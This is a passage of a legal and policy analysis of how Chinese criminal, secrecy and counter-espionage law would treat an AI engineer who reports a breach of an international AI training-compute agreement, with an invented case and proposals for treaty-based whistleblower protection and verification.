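There appears to be no public case of an AI employee in China being punished for disclosing a safety problem. The authorities may tolerate such disclosures, or hardly anyone may make them. Chinese employees have so far had no international AI limits to report violations of. An employer could also dismiss someone quietly, or a court could convict them in secret without mentioning AI. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how the authorities would respond to the first insider report to a treaty body.

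### Prosecutions, acquittals and closed trials

Chinese prosecutors approved 664,000 arrests and prosecuted about 1.4 million people for all crimes in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Older official yearbooks gave separate totals for crimes endangering state security, which include subversion and separatism as well as espionage and supplying secrets abroad. Prosecutors charged about 1,400 people with such crimes in 2008, an unusually high number for that period. No recent public figure seems to exist for Article 111 alone. Such a figure would also miss cases like Jiang Tianyong's, in which the police began with secrecy offences but the court convicted him of a different crime.

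Acquittals are rare for any crime. In 2023, Chinese courts acquitted 465 defendants in cases brought by public prosecutors, fewer than one in 3,000 of the people prosecuted that year. The figure excludes cases that prosecutors dropped before trial, such as Li Hongyuan's.

A defendant can occasionally be acquitted of a secrecy charge, but acquittal does not guarantee release. Zhao Yan, a Chinese researcher for The New York Times, was accused of leaking state secrets after the newspaper correctly reported in 2004 that Jiang Zemin, the former president, planned to give up his last major post. In August 2006, a Beijing court acquitted him of that charge for lack of evidence but sentenced him to three years in prison on an unrelated fraud charge, which he denied. He had already been in custody for nearly two years.

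Chinese criminal procedure law requires courts to hear state secrets cases in closed session but announce the verdicts publicly. In state security cases, a detained suspect's lawyer needs the investigators' permission to visit during the investigation. In August 2024, a Suzhou court also tried Li Wenzu's fellow campaigner Xu Yan and her husband, the lawyer Yu Wensheng, behind closed doors for inciting subversion, according to the Secretary-General's report.

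A court can restrict access even to a trial that appears public. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Free Jiang Tianyong & End Suppression on Lawyers* (2017) reported that officials broadcast parts of Jiang's hearing online but kept his supporters and international observers out of the courthouse. The government also chose his lawyer after refusing to let him meet those his family had hired. Someone tried for reporting to a treaty body might likewise have no one independent to witness what the prosecution presented.

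Hong Kong publishes more enforcement data than mainland China. According to the Hong Kong Police Force, there were 385 arrests on suspicion of national security offences between July 2020 and the end of 2025, and about 60% of those arrested were prosecuted. The city's largest national security trial, of 47 opposition figures, ended in 45 convictions and two acquittals. These were mainly political cases in a separate legal system, so they are a poor guide to how a mainland court would treat an engineer.

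### Which cases become public

Chinese courts usually publish nothing about state security cases, but the MSS and a publisher linked to the secrecy administration increasingly publicise selected ones as warnings, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Officials therefore choose which cases and details become public. They did not reveal when Liu or Ma was sentenced, or which countries had employed them. CBS News said it was unclear whether Ma had been executed, and China treats its execution statistics as state secrets.

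Cases that suit a public warning tend to involve greed, a foreign spy and a severe punishment. A scientist who disclosed a dangerous project for reasons of conscience would be a less useful example, because some readers might sympathise. The share of leakers who acted for money is therefore probably lower than the publicised cases suggest, and those cases also exclude anyone the authorities failed to catch.

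The other cases mostly became known through relatives, lawyers, colleagues or human rights groups, so cases involving journalists and activists who already had contacts abroad were more likely to be reported. An engineer at a military AI laboratory might have no such contacts, and the engineer's family might keep quiet in the hope of a lighter sentence, so the case could be missing from both the official warnings and the foreign reports.

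Nobody can therefore use the public cases to calculate an informant's chance of being caught or the average sentence. The cases are more useful for predicting what potential informants will believe about the risks. Baomiguan used Zhu's conviction to call for regular secrecy training and counter-espionage campaigns for people with access to state secrets. An engineer with that access is likely to hear about Zhu and Ma, but much less likely to hear that a court once acquitted a man accused of leaking secrets to an American newspaper.

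## Six possible reports tested against present law

Under present Chinese law, an engineer who discovered a breach of an AI agreement could probably report it to the company's compliance office or a Chinese ministry without committing a crime. Sending the same evidence to the treaty body or a foreign journalist would risk up to five years in prison, or more if a court found serious harm. Moving abroad first would make arrest much less likely but would not make the report lawful.

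### The invented case

The following case is invented. An engineer who is a Chinese citizen schedules computing jobs at a private laboratory in Hangzhou. China has joined an agreement that caps the computation used in a single training run, but it has not changed its laws. The engineer finds logs of a run at three times the cap. The logs carry no secrecy mark, the model is a commercial one, and the engineer is not formally designated as secrets-related personnel. As far as the engineer knows, the company acted alone. The engineer has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement and wants no money. Each report contains a short description and copies of three logs.

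Article 3 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* forbids courts to convict anyone for an act that the law does not explicitly make a crime. No Chinese law makes it a crime to exceed the cap. The managers would therefore commit no crime merely by approving the run, but the engineer might commit one by revealing it.

| Report | Likely status of the information | Possible offence and penalty | Protection | Main uncertainty |
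|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the compliance office | Trade secret, still inside the company | Probably none | Labour law, against unlawful dismissal | Whether managers approved the run |
| To a Chinese ministry | Trade secret, shown to the state | Probably none if the report is honest | Weak: a ban on retaliation by officials | Whether the ministry can act, or already knew |
| In an anonymous post on a Chinese website | Trade secret, now public | Infringing trade secrets: up to 3 years, or 3 to 10 if especially serious. "Picking quarrels": usually up to 5 years | None | Which offence the police would choose |
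| To the treaty body, from inside China | Probably intelligence, and a trade secret | Article 111: up to 5 years, or 5 to 10 for serious harm. Article 219-1: up to 5 years, or 5 or more if serious | None | Whether a court would accept that the logs bear on national security |
| To a foreign journalist | The same | The same, with a greater risk of a finding of serious harm | None | How much harm a court would blame on publication |
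| To the treaty body, after moving abroad | The same | The same | Distance from the Chinese police, but no legal protection in China | Whether the engineer ever returns |

The sentencing ranges for Article 111, which covers supplying secrets or intelligence abroad, assume that the logs are intelligence and that their disclosure did no especially serious harm. The sentence could be higher if the secrecy administration found that the unmarked logs were state secrets.

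### Reports inside China

The logs are probably trade secrets. Taylor Wessing's *Checklist for Protection of Trade Secrets in Employment Relationships under Chinese Law* (2020) quotes the statutory test, under which a trade secret is commercial information that is unknown to the public, has commercial value and is subject to the owner's confidentiality measures. A rival could learn from the logs how the laboratory uses its chips, and the company has made its staff sign confidentiality agreements.

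Showing the logs to the compliance office does not disclose them outside the company, but it puts the person reporting at risk later. If a treaty inspector asked about the same run a month later, the company would already have the name of someone who had complained about it.

A report to a ministry takes the information outside the company. Article 219 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* punishes disclosing trade secrets in breach of a confidentiality duty, with no express exception for reports to the authorities. A prosecutor would still have little reason to charge someone for telling the state what a company was hiding from it. But the ministry might have no power to enforce the cap, and it could pass the report to the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

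A colleague who helped the MSS catch the engineer would have better legal protection than the engineer. Under Article 46 of the Counter-Espionage Law (National People's Congress translation), people who assist counter-espionage work can ask for protection if they or their close relatives are in danger. Article 60 allows up to ten days' detention for anyone who retaliates against them.

The anonymous post would reach far more people than a message to the treaty body, but it fits the national security offences less well. The Supreme People's Court rule on online publication covers only state secrets, so it would not cover a post containing unclassified logs. Prosecutors could use Article 111 instead, but they would have to show that the engineer meant the post for a reader abroad.

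Trade-secret law is the more obvious basis for punishing the post. Publishing the logs destroys their secrecy, and the company could easily claim a loss above the 300,000 yuan that can make a case serious. The engineer could post only the accusation, but the company might then call it a lie. Article 221 allows up to two years in prison for fabricating facts to damage a business's reputation, if the losses are heavy or the circumstances otherwise serious. The logs would help disprove that charge, but publishing them exposes the engineer to the trade-secret charge.

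### The treaty body and the journalist

The outcome of a prosecution under Article 111 would depend on whether the logs were intelligence, meaning unpublished information that bears on national security and interests. The engineer could argue that a private company was training a commercial model and that nobody had marked the logs as sensitive. Prosecutors could reply that China had joined an international agreement on such training runs because they affect its security, and that evidence of a breach would damage its foreign relations. A court would probably accept the prosecution's argument, so the agreement would make it harder to present the logs as ordinary business records.

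The secrecy administration could influence both the verdict and the sentence. It could determine whether the logs were intelligence and, under Article 38 of the National People's Congress text of the Counter-Espionage Law, assess the harm. The maximum sentence here could be five years or ten, depending on that assessment.

**The treaty body as a foreign recipient.** No published Chinese judgment or commentary appears to address disclosure to an international organisation that China has joined. A defence lawyer could argue that Article 111 of the Criminal Law does not cover international organisations because it does not name them, whereas Article 164, on commercial bribery, lists officials of a "public international organization" separately from those of a foreign country. The argument is weak because Article 111 covers any organisation outside the border.

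The trade-secret offence in Article 219-1 is similarly broad. The National Law Review, a US legal news site, notes that the offence covers any foreign beneficiary, while the US Economic Espionage Act covers only those that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. A treaty body would more easily count as a beneficiary under the Chinese wording.

The engineer would also have difficulty arguing that the report was not "illegal" because China had promised to share such information with the treaty body. That promise would bind the state but would not authorise an employee to carry it out, and the company has not consented either.

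The first Shanghai conviction under Article 219-1, the trade-secret offence, gives some idea of the likely sentence. According to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, a US intellectual property law firm, a court sentenced a defendant named Zheng to two years and six months in prison, fined him 10,000 yuan and confiscated his illegal gains. The engineer takes no money, which should count in their favour. But when a single act fits two crimes, Chinese courts normally punish it under the heavier one, so the trade-secret offence would matter most if the charge under Article 111 failed.

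The company could also sue. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, the owner of trade secrets can sue an employee who takes them, either for breach of contract or for infringement, and can also sue anyone who induces an employee to break a confidentiality duty. A treaty body that requested the logs might be accused of inducing such a breach, though international organisations usually have immunity from such suits.

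**Being caught before sending.** Liability would begin before the logs reached the treaty body. If officers found the engineer assembling the files to send, a court could treat this as preparation for a crime and impose a lighter sentence or none. An upload that failed for technical reasons would be an attempt, for which the court could reduce the sentence but would not have to. If the engineer voluntarily deleted the draft and had caused no harm, Article 24 would require the court to impose no punishment.

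**Consequences beyond prison.** Anyone convicted under Article 111 also loses political rights, including freedom of speech and the press, for a period set by the court. The court may confiscate some or all of the person's property. If the engineer had used their job to commit the crime, the court could also ban them from the profession for three to five years after release.

A court can suspend a prison sentence of three years or less only if the offender has shown repentance and meets other conditions. An engineer hoping for a suspended sentence might therefore retract the report. The treaty body would then have to decide whether the retraction was sincere, and would do better to rely on the logs.

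**The journalist.** The main difference from reporting to a treaty body is that a foreign journalist would publish the information. A treaty body could investigate the run confidentially, but a newspaper would tell every foreign government at once, giving prosecutors more evidence of harm. The engineer would also lose the weak argument that China had agreed to cooperate with the recipient. If the newspaper's Chinese news assistant handled the logs, the MSS could question the assistant, who would have to answer.

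### Reporting after moving abroad

Suppose the engineer takes a job in Singapore and reports from there. Article 7 extends the Criminal Law to Chinese citizens abroad, but lets the authorities exempt them from punishment if the maximum sentence for the offence is three years or less. That is the wording of the official English text; an older translation of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* has exemption from investigation. Neither exemption covers an offence under Article 111, because even its lowest sentencing range has a maximum of five years.

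An engineer who published classified logs online instead of sending them to someone in particular might qualify for this exemption for crimes committed abroad, because the basic maximum for leaking state secrets under Article 398 is three years. Prosecutors could avoid the exemption by arguing that the engineer meant the logs for foreigners, or that the leak was especially serious, which raises the maximum to seven years. State functionaries and military personnel do not qualify for the exemption.

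**Changing nationality.** Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily become citizens of another country automatically lose their Chinese nationality. If the engineer reported after that, Article 8 would apply instead of Article 7. Article 8 covers foreigners who commit crimes abroad against China or its citizens, but only if the minimum sentence is at least three years and the act is also punishable where it took place. The lowest sentencing range in Article 111 starts below three years, and few countries would punish someone for telling an international organisation about a treaty violation.

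This protection has a large gap because Article 6 treats a crime as committed in China if either the act or its consequences occur there. Prosecutors could argue that a report sent from Singapore damaged Chinese security in China, or that the crime began when the engineer copied the logs in Hangzhou. Someone who left without copying anything and later described the run from memory would have a better case under Article 8, but might still lose.

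**Waiting for the case to expire.** Chinese law limits the time for prosecuting a crime. For Article 111, the periods are:

- 10 years if the maximum sentence is five years
- 15 years if the maximum is ten years
- 20 years if the maximum is life imprisonment or death, with a possible extension by the country's highest prosecutors' office

The limitation period starts when the engineer commits the crime, not when they leave the laboratory, so waiting five years before reporting would not use up any of it. The limit also stops applying if the engineer evades investigation after the authorities have opened a case. A court might regard staying in Singapore as evasion, and the engineer might not know whether a case existed.

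Since 2018, Chinese courts have been able to try a defendant who is abroad for serious crimes against national security, with approval from the highest prosecutors' office. If convicted, the engineer could lose a flat in Hangzhou even without ever returning. Article 59 protects relatives' property, so the engineer's parents should not lose their home. A trial in another country would not prevent a Chinese one, although the Chinese court could reduce or waive the punishment if the engineer had already served a sentence abroad for the same act.

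Chinese law also gives some people abroad a reason to confess. Under Article 55 of the Counter-Espionage Law, someone who was coerced or induced into joining a spy or "hostile" organisation abroad may escape liability by confessing at a Chinese embassy and showing repentance. A treaty body is unlikely to fit either label, but Chinese officials could still suggest to a frightened engineer that it does. The treaty body should therefore avoid telling one source about another.

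### Changing one fact at a time

Classifying the logs makes all six reports riskier. A state order makes the two reports inside China much less safe, even if nobody has marked the logs as classified. Withholding technical data removes most of the trade-secret risk, but reports to foreign recipients still carry the risk of prosecution for the main offence.

**Suppose all three logs are classified** as confidential, the lowest level. Because there are three of them, sending them to the treaty body would now normally bring five to ten years in prison. So would sending them to the journalist or making the report from Singapore.

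The two reports inside China would change too, and neither would still be clearly lawful. Under Article 21 of the State Secrets Law, in the text published by NPC Observer, someone outside the group permitted to know a secret needs approval to see it from the organisation's head or a person the head has designated. If the compliance officer lacked that approval, showing them the logs could be a leak. A ministry official might also have no right to see the logs, and sending them to the ministry by ordinary email would break the rules on transmitting secrets. A minor breach would more likely lead to discipline than to prison.

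The likely charge for the anonymous post would become leaking state secrets, which carries at most seven years in prison, less than the ten-year maximum for especially serious trade-secret infringement. The shorter maximum would reassure few engineers, because the MSS would have a stronger reason to look for the author of a classified leak.

**A state body ordered the run.** In this case the logs are still unmarked, but the engineer learns that a state body told the company to exceed the cap. The engineer would find it much harder to claim ignorance of the run's importance to national security, so a conviction for supplying state secrets becomes more likely, even without the mark.

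If the state had ordered the violation, the compliance office could do little, because the company would be following instructions. A report to a ministry could reach the officials who gave the order, or leak the order if it was secret. The likely sentence for reporting to the treaty body or the journalist would be longer, because proof of a deliberate violation by the state could lead to sanctions.

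Some colleagues could also be charged with defection under Article 109 if they held state secrets and fled abroad. The article covers state functionaries, and Article 93 includes in that category people whom a state organ assigns to perform public service in a private company. The maximum sentence is normally five years, rising to ten in serious cases. The engineer in the invented case is an ordinary private employee, so Article 109 would not apply.

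**The engineer supplies no technical data.** In the last variation, the engineer tells the treaty body only that the laboratory has exceeded the cap. The trade-secret charge becomes weak, because this fact would have little commercial value to a rival. The engineer would also leave no record of copying files.

Article 111 would still apply. The court's definition of intelligence refers to matters, not documents, so a single sentence can qualify. The violation is the most sensitive fact in the logs, and the engineer has disclosed it. Leaving out the details might persuade a court that the harm was small, and Article 13 excludes acts from criminal liability if they are "manifestly minor" and the harm is not serious. Even then, state security officials could impose up to 15 days' detention if they found collusion with the treaty body.

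Leaving data out of the anonymous post could make a criminal conviction less likely, since an unclassified accusation discloses neither a trade secret nor a state secret. The police could still treat the post as a false rumour, and the engineer would have offered no proof that it was true.

A bare accusation would also give the treaty body little to check. The most useful details to add would be the site and approximate dates of the run, because inspectors could use them to check the claim without learning how the model worked. Adding them would probably not revive the trade-secret charge, but it would make the report more effective, and a Chinese court might see the report as more harmful.

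## What a treaty and Chinese law would have to change

A Chinese criminal court would probably convict an informant even if a treaty promised that nobody would punish them. For the promise to protect informants, China's legislature would have to write it into Chinese law, most directly as an exemption for reports to the treaty body. Officials could also take smaller steps under existing law, such as declassifying certain facts or authorising staff to speak to inspectors. These would make some disclosures lawful but give little help to someone exposing a violation that the government wanted to hide.

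### How treaties take effect in China

China's constitution doesn't specify whether a treaty outranks ordinary law or whether judges may apply one directly. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, bars a state from using its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. Other governments could therefore protest if China imprisoned an informant whom a treaty protected, but that would not give the informant a defence at trial.

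Chinese officials have given UN committees inconsistent accounts of how treaties work in domestic law. Ahl (2011) compared these accounts in *Statements of the Chinese Government before Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. In 1990 a delegation said that treaties took precedence wherever "subtle differences" with Chinese law remained. In 2000 another said that individuals could rely on the UN torture convention in court, but Ahl found no court practice to support this. In other statements, officials said that China had to take specific measures to give treaties domestic effect. Ahl concluded that Chinese courts do not apply human rights treaties directly, and that the obligations take effect only through particular laws, which would not normally mention the treaty.

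China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Courts Apply International Human Rights Treaties?* (2021) reported that judges disagree about applying international human rights treaties and that some courts had actively applied them in recent years. Setting aside a national security offence because of a treaty would be a much larger step for a court.

Treaties have a clearer place in civil cases. Conflict of Laws' *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* explains that the old civil code provisions giving treaties priority lapsed in 2021. Under an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (2023), in force since January 2024, judges must follow a treaty if it differs from Chinese law in a civil or commercial case with a foreign element. If a laboratory sued a former engineer in Singapore for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the treaty made such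 agreements void, the engineer might win. But Article 7 of the interpretation forbids judges to apply a treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security and public interest, and the laboratory would probably argue that it would. The interpretation does not cover criminal cases.

### The Foreign Relations Law of 2023

The Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, contains a similar security exception. In Xinhua's English text, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), Article 30 commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but Article 31 provides that implementing and applying them "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests".

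Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, called Article 31 the law's most concerning provision. He argued that its vague wording creates legal uncertainty, because Beijing could interpret national security and the other interests it protects broadly, and later change its view of what harms them. The government could sincerely accept immunity for informants when it signed an AI agreement, then decide years later that applying that immunity to one damaging report would undermine national security.

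A defence lawyer could cite Article 20, which commits China to uphold international arms-control regimes, and argue that the informant had served state policy. But under Article 8, individuals who break the law and harm China's interests during international exchanges must be held accountable. A judge would probably find Article 8 easier to reconcile with the Criminal Law.

Article 30 also bars treaties from contravening the constitution, which obliges citizens to keep state secrets. This need not prevent an exemption, because the constitution does not define "state secret" and the legislature could decide that evidence of a treaty violation is not one.

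Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. Ahl reports that some Chinese scholars regard ratification as comparable to passing legislation, so that no further act is needed. Even if they are right, a court might decide that a clause addressed to governments gives an individual no defence. The Standing Committee could remove this doubt by passing an implementing law when it ratifies the treaty. Other governments could refuse to let the treaty take effect until it does.

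### Declassifying facts that matter to the treaty

Officials can make some facts safe to disclose without a new law. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, in the text published by NPC Observer, an organisation that classified a matter while deciding or handling it may choose to publish that matter. Official publication then counts as declassification.

If the agreement required China to publish the size and location of every large training run, employees could discuss the published figures with the treaty body and compare them with what they had seen at work. But the employees with something to report would be those who found a run missing from the list, and that run would still be unpublished.

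The secrecy administration could instead announce that the size, date and location of training runs are not state secrets, whether or not anyone has published them. Article 15 requires it to adjust the classification catalogues as circumstances change. Under Article 24, organisations must review all their own secrets every year and promptly declassify any that no longer qualify because a catalogue has changed.

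Officials could make such an announcement quickly and still keep model weights and training methods secret, but they could reverse it just as quickly. It would not cover military projects, because the Central Military Commission sets the catalogue for military secrets. The unpublished facts could also still count as "intelligence" under Article 111 of the Criminal Law unless the Supreme People's Court changed its definition.

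### Authorised disclosure to the treaty body

Article 37 of the State Secrets Law lets organisations give state secrets to foreign recipients, including a foreign body's office in China, if they follow "relevant state provisions". The 2010 version of the law set out the procedure itself, requiring approval from a central or provincial government department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The current version leaves the procedure to other rules, so the government could probably design one for a treaty body without amending the law.

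Standing permission would suit routine declarations and inspections. If a laboratory had permission to give the treaty body its job logs, an employee who sent them as part of their work would not be providing them "illegally". The treaty body would promise to keep the logs confidential, which might make the security services more willing to agree.

However, a laboratory hiding a training run would not tell its staff to send the records. Article 37 covers organisations and does not mention employees acting on their own. The government could try to authorise every employee in advance, but a prosecutor might argue that only the legislature could extend the article to them.

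### An exemption in Chinese law

A law exempting reports to the treaty body would give informants the strongest protection, because it would bind prosecutors and judges. It would resemble Rotblat's proposal for a legal right to report violations. Courts generally judge an act under the law in force when it took place, unless a later law is more lenient, so anyone who reported while the exemption was in force should remain protected even if China later repealed it or left the treaty.

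An exemption from Article 111 alone would leave many other ways to punish an informant. A full exemption would need to change at least these rules:

| Existing rule | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Criminal Law, Articles 111 and 398 | A report to the treaty body is not illegal provision or leaking |
| Criminal Law, Articles 219 and 219-1, and employment contracts | A duty of confidentiality to an employer does not prevent a report |
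| Criminal Law, Article 282, and Counter-Espionage Law, Article 61 | An employee may copy and keep the records needed for a report |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Articles 4 and 54 | Contact with the treaty body is not espionage and cannot lead to detention or a fine |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 16, and State Secrets Law, Article 47 | Colleagues need not tell the authorities about a report |
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Officers may not make colleagues or platforms help identify an informant |
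| Exit rules in the State Secrets Law, Counter-Espionage Law and border laws | Officials may not stop someone from travelling because of a report or a planned interview |

The legislature would also have to decide what an informant may disclose. An exemption for "information showing a breach" would help the engineer in the invented case, who has three logs of one oversized run. An exemption for any document an employee thought relevant might cover an entire military database, and no government is likely to accept such a broad exemption. The law could instead list what a report may contain, such as the site, the dates, the computing power used and the names of those responsible. Model weights and source code could remain protected.

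The exemption also needs to cover honest mistakes, by protecting anyone who reasonably believed their report was true when they made it. If it covered only true reports, an engineer who misread a log could go to prison. This wording is also safer than a good-faith requirement, which would make a court examine the informant's motives and let prosecutors point to a quarrel with a manager or an application for a foreign job.

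The security services would object that a foreign spy could pose as a treaty official. The law could address this by protecting only reports sent to published addresses or handed to accredited officials. Beijing would also want the United States to accept the same rule, so Congress would have to amend American secrecy law.

A trial period might be easier to agree on. China's Legislation Law lets the legislature suspend parts of a law for a set time and purpose, and the legislature has used this power for economic reforms in free-trade zones. The legislature could exempt AI reports for three years and then review the results. But few people might use the exemption when it was about to expire, even if reports made during the trial remained lawful afterwards.

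The Supreme People's Court could help more quickly by revising its 2001 interpretation so that evidence of a treaty violation does not count as "intelligence". This would protect people who disclosed unclassified records, but it could not legalize the disclosure of a properly classified secret.

### A Chinese office that must forward reports

The agreement could require China to create an office that accepts reports from AI staff and forwards them all to the treaty body. Employees would then be reporting to the Chinese state, which avoids most of the Article 111 problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each member to name a national authority as its contact with the organisation that runs the convention, and China's is part of the industry ministry. But that authority sends the government's own declarations and has no duty to pass on employees' complaints.

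Like the existing domestic channels, the office would be least reliable if the government had ordered the violation. It might delay the report, remove details or give the informant's name to the MSS. A deadline of two or three days would leave less time for this but would not prevent it.

Employees could encrypt their reports with a key published by the treaty body, so that the treaty body could read them but the office could not. If the office numbered each report, the treaty body would notice when one went missing. But the office could refuse to number a report, and it could record who delivered it. The MSS would also have to let a Chinese office send possible state secrets abroad unchecked, which it would probably resist more strongly than a published exemption.

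### Interviews under arms-control treaties

Inspectors could interview employees instead of waiting for them to report. If China had agreed to the interviews, an employee who answered relevant questions would be acting with the state's permission. Employees would not need to contact inspectors secretly, and one who reported a violation might be hard to distinguish from colleagues who had also been interviewed.

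China has already turned treaty duties into domestic rules for companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the convention, and has since received hundreds of international inspections. The regulations mainly create duties for companies, which must report data and accept supervision, and give individual employees no right to report a violation abroad.

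Under the convention's verification annex, inspectors may interview any staff at a facility, but only in the presence of the government's representatives. The government may object to a question it considers irrelevant. If the inspectors insist, they must submit the question in writing to the government, which then answers it. They can record any refusal in their report. An employee can therefore speak lawfully, but has no privacy and no protection if their answer embarrasses the officials in the room.

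The convention protects governments' information much more carefully than it protects people. A government can designate information about itself as confidential, inspectors may ask only for what they need, and the organisation's staff must keep its secrets for five years after they leave. An AI agreement could copy these rules to reassure Beijing that an interview about a training run would not expose a model's design.

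The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives its inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. They may question a site's operators during a visit, but government representatives may accompany the inspectors. China's own protocol, in force since 2002, is much narrower than the model because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It mainly covers nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. It therefore gives Chinese nuclear engineers no private channel to the agency.

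The strongest interview rights were those imposed on Iraq, a model China would not accept for itself. In November 2002, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let weapons inspectors interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country, and allowed them to help interviewees and their families leave. Formal permission to speak alone did not persuade most of the people asked that it was safe. By early March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq.

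### Protection from reprisals in the UN system

Some UN human rights treaties protect the individual more directly. The Optional Protocol to the torture convention lets a UN committee visit prisons and speak to people in private. It also forbids officials to punish anyone for giving the committee information, "whether true or false". The Optional Protocol to the convention on discrimination against women requires governments to protect people from ill-treatment or intimidation for contacting its committee. China has joined neither protocol.

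China has joined the UN Convention against Corruption, but the convention only requires governments to consider protecting people who report corruption in good faith to the competent authorities. A senior UN official leads the organization's work on reprisals and can publicize cases, but cannot release a prisoner.

| Precedent | What an employee gets | Binding on China? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A lawful interview, with officials present | Yes |
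| IAEA model Additional Protocol | Questions from inspectors during a visit, usually with officials present | No, China has a narrower version |
| Security Council order on Iraq, 2002 | A private interview, and help for the family to leave | No |
| Optional Protocol to the torture convention | A private conversation and a ban on any punishment | No |
| Convention against Corruption | Possible protection for a report to the authorities | Yes |

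A treaty body could also give some people immunity by appointing them as experts. Under a 1946 convention that China joined in 1979, states may not arrest or detain experts on UN missions. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that the convention protected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom the UN had asked to write a report, even against his own government. Romania had already stopped him from travelling to present it. An AI agreement could give similar immunity to a few named employees at each laboratory, but the government would know who they were and could keep them away from secret projects.

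### Proposals for AI agreements

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements often recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year. It proposes asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The estimate of less than a year seems optimistic for China if it includes the time needed to change the criminal law and persuade employees to trust the change.

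The fullest legal text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its whistleblower article covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who act in good faith, as well as relatives and associates put at risk by a report. Governments would have to:

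- prevent dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and travel restrictions in response to a report
- treat confidentiality agreements as void if they limit protected reports
- set up domestic channels that work with the treaty body's own
- offer asylum and safe-conduct travel documents to whistleblowers and their families

Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. On paper, this covers most of the dangers a Chinese engineer would face, but the whistleblower article names no national secrecy law and does not expressly require governments to amend one. A separate article requires them to change their laws where necessary to punish banned research. The draft should just as explicitly require them to change secrecy and espionage laws, because a Chinese court would otherwise have to choose between a general treaty promise and a specific criminal law.

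Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China interview researchers, and that a researcher's home state be allowed to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. A Chinese official could therefore listen while an American official questioned a Chinese engineer. China could also block an inspection prompted by a Chinese insider's report, because the draft requires the agreement's executive council, which would include China, to approve a challenge inspection (an inspection of a suspected site) by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

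In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to how an employee could speak without being caught. They point out that ordinary encrypted messaging is little use to someone who may be on camera or whose computer is compromised. They propose that the inspecting side physically secure a building near the laboratory. The laboratory would regularly send relevant employees there, and everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not identify an informant.

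A company with 100,000 employees could not practically send them all, so Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most relevant staff. A government might send impostors or leave out people who know too much, so inspectors could compare the names with published research and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. They could also ask employees to check the laboratory's declarations on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. This might expose a false declaration without giving inspectors the underlying code.

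Equal visits provide less cover if few people know about a violation. If 200 employees visit the building and a report then describes a run that only six of them worked on, the MSS would have six suspects. The treaty body could delay its response or look for other evidence of the run before questioning the government, though a delay would give the laboratory more time to finish training.

The working paper recommends agreeing in advance what employees may disclose. They could describe a suspected violation and give enough detail to investigate it, but could not transfer models, data or code outside a system designed to protect them. This fits the limited exemption that Chinese law would need, but the paper's section on whistleblowers does not discuss which criminal laws a government would have to change. The paper also acknowledges that a government might defeat the programme by dividing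 up the work and choosing loyal staff.

### Testing a promise of immunity

The main objection to all these measures is that outsiders cannot verify whether a promise not to punish someone is being kept. The MSS could question an informant in secret, prosecutors could charge the informant with something else, such as fraud, and an employer could give another reason for firing them. Potential informants also have to trust the promise before anyone knows whether the government will keep it.

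Official assurances to foreigners are weak evidence of what officials will do. Ahl warned that statements to international organisations may be propaganda and have no effect on how officials apply the law inside China. He added that domestic statements in line with Party policy may matter more than the wording of a law. A published Party instruction telling the MSS not to act against informants would therefore be more convincing than a speech to an international organisation.

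A treaty body couldn't verify that China would refrain from punishing informants, but it could test whether China was taking steps that would be hard to reconcile with a plan to punish them.

Anyone can check whether China has published an exemption for informants from each of the rules that threaten them. If it changed Article 111 but kept the power to detain people for 15 days, the gap would be obvious. A new court interpretation and instructions to prosecutors would be further evidence of change. This check is easy and can expose an empty promise early, but it cannot show how officers behave when no outsider is watching.

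**Permitted travel.** The treaty body could choose laboratory employees at random and invite them, with their spouses and children, to interviews in another country. It could record how many arrived and how long approval took. One refusal might have an innocent explanation, but repeated refusals from the same laboratory would be suspicious. The test would be especially informative when it included staff and relatives on the reported approval list.

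For unmonitored interviews, inspectors could check whether they were able to choose the employees, secure the room and speak without an official present. Refusals would need careful interpretation, because frightened people may stay silent even when their government has no violation to hide. Most of the Iraqis approached for such interviews declined, yet investigators later found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

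A treaty body could ask to meet interviewees again a year later to check that they had not been imprisoned. Suppose it had interviewed 200 employees and China had since imprisoned ten of them. A random sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If China had imprisoned only the one person who reported a violation, the chance would fall to 25%. Inspectors would therefore need to meet everyone again, or always include the informant in a group large enough to hide which person they were checking on.

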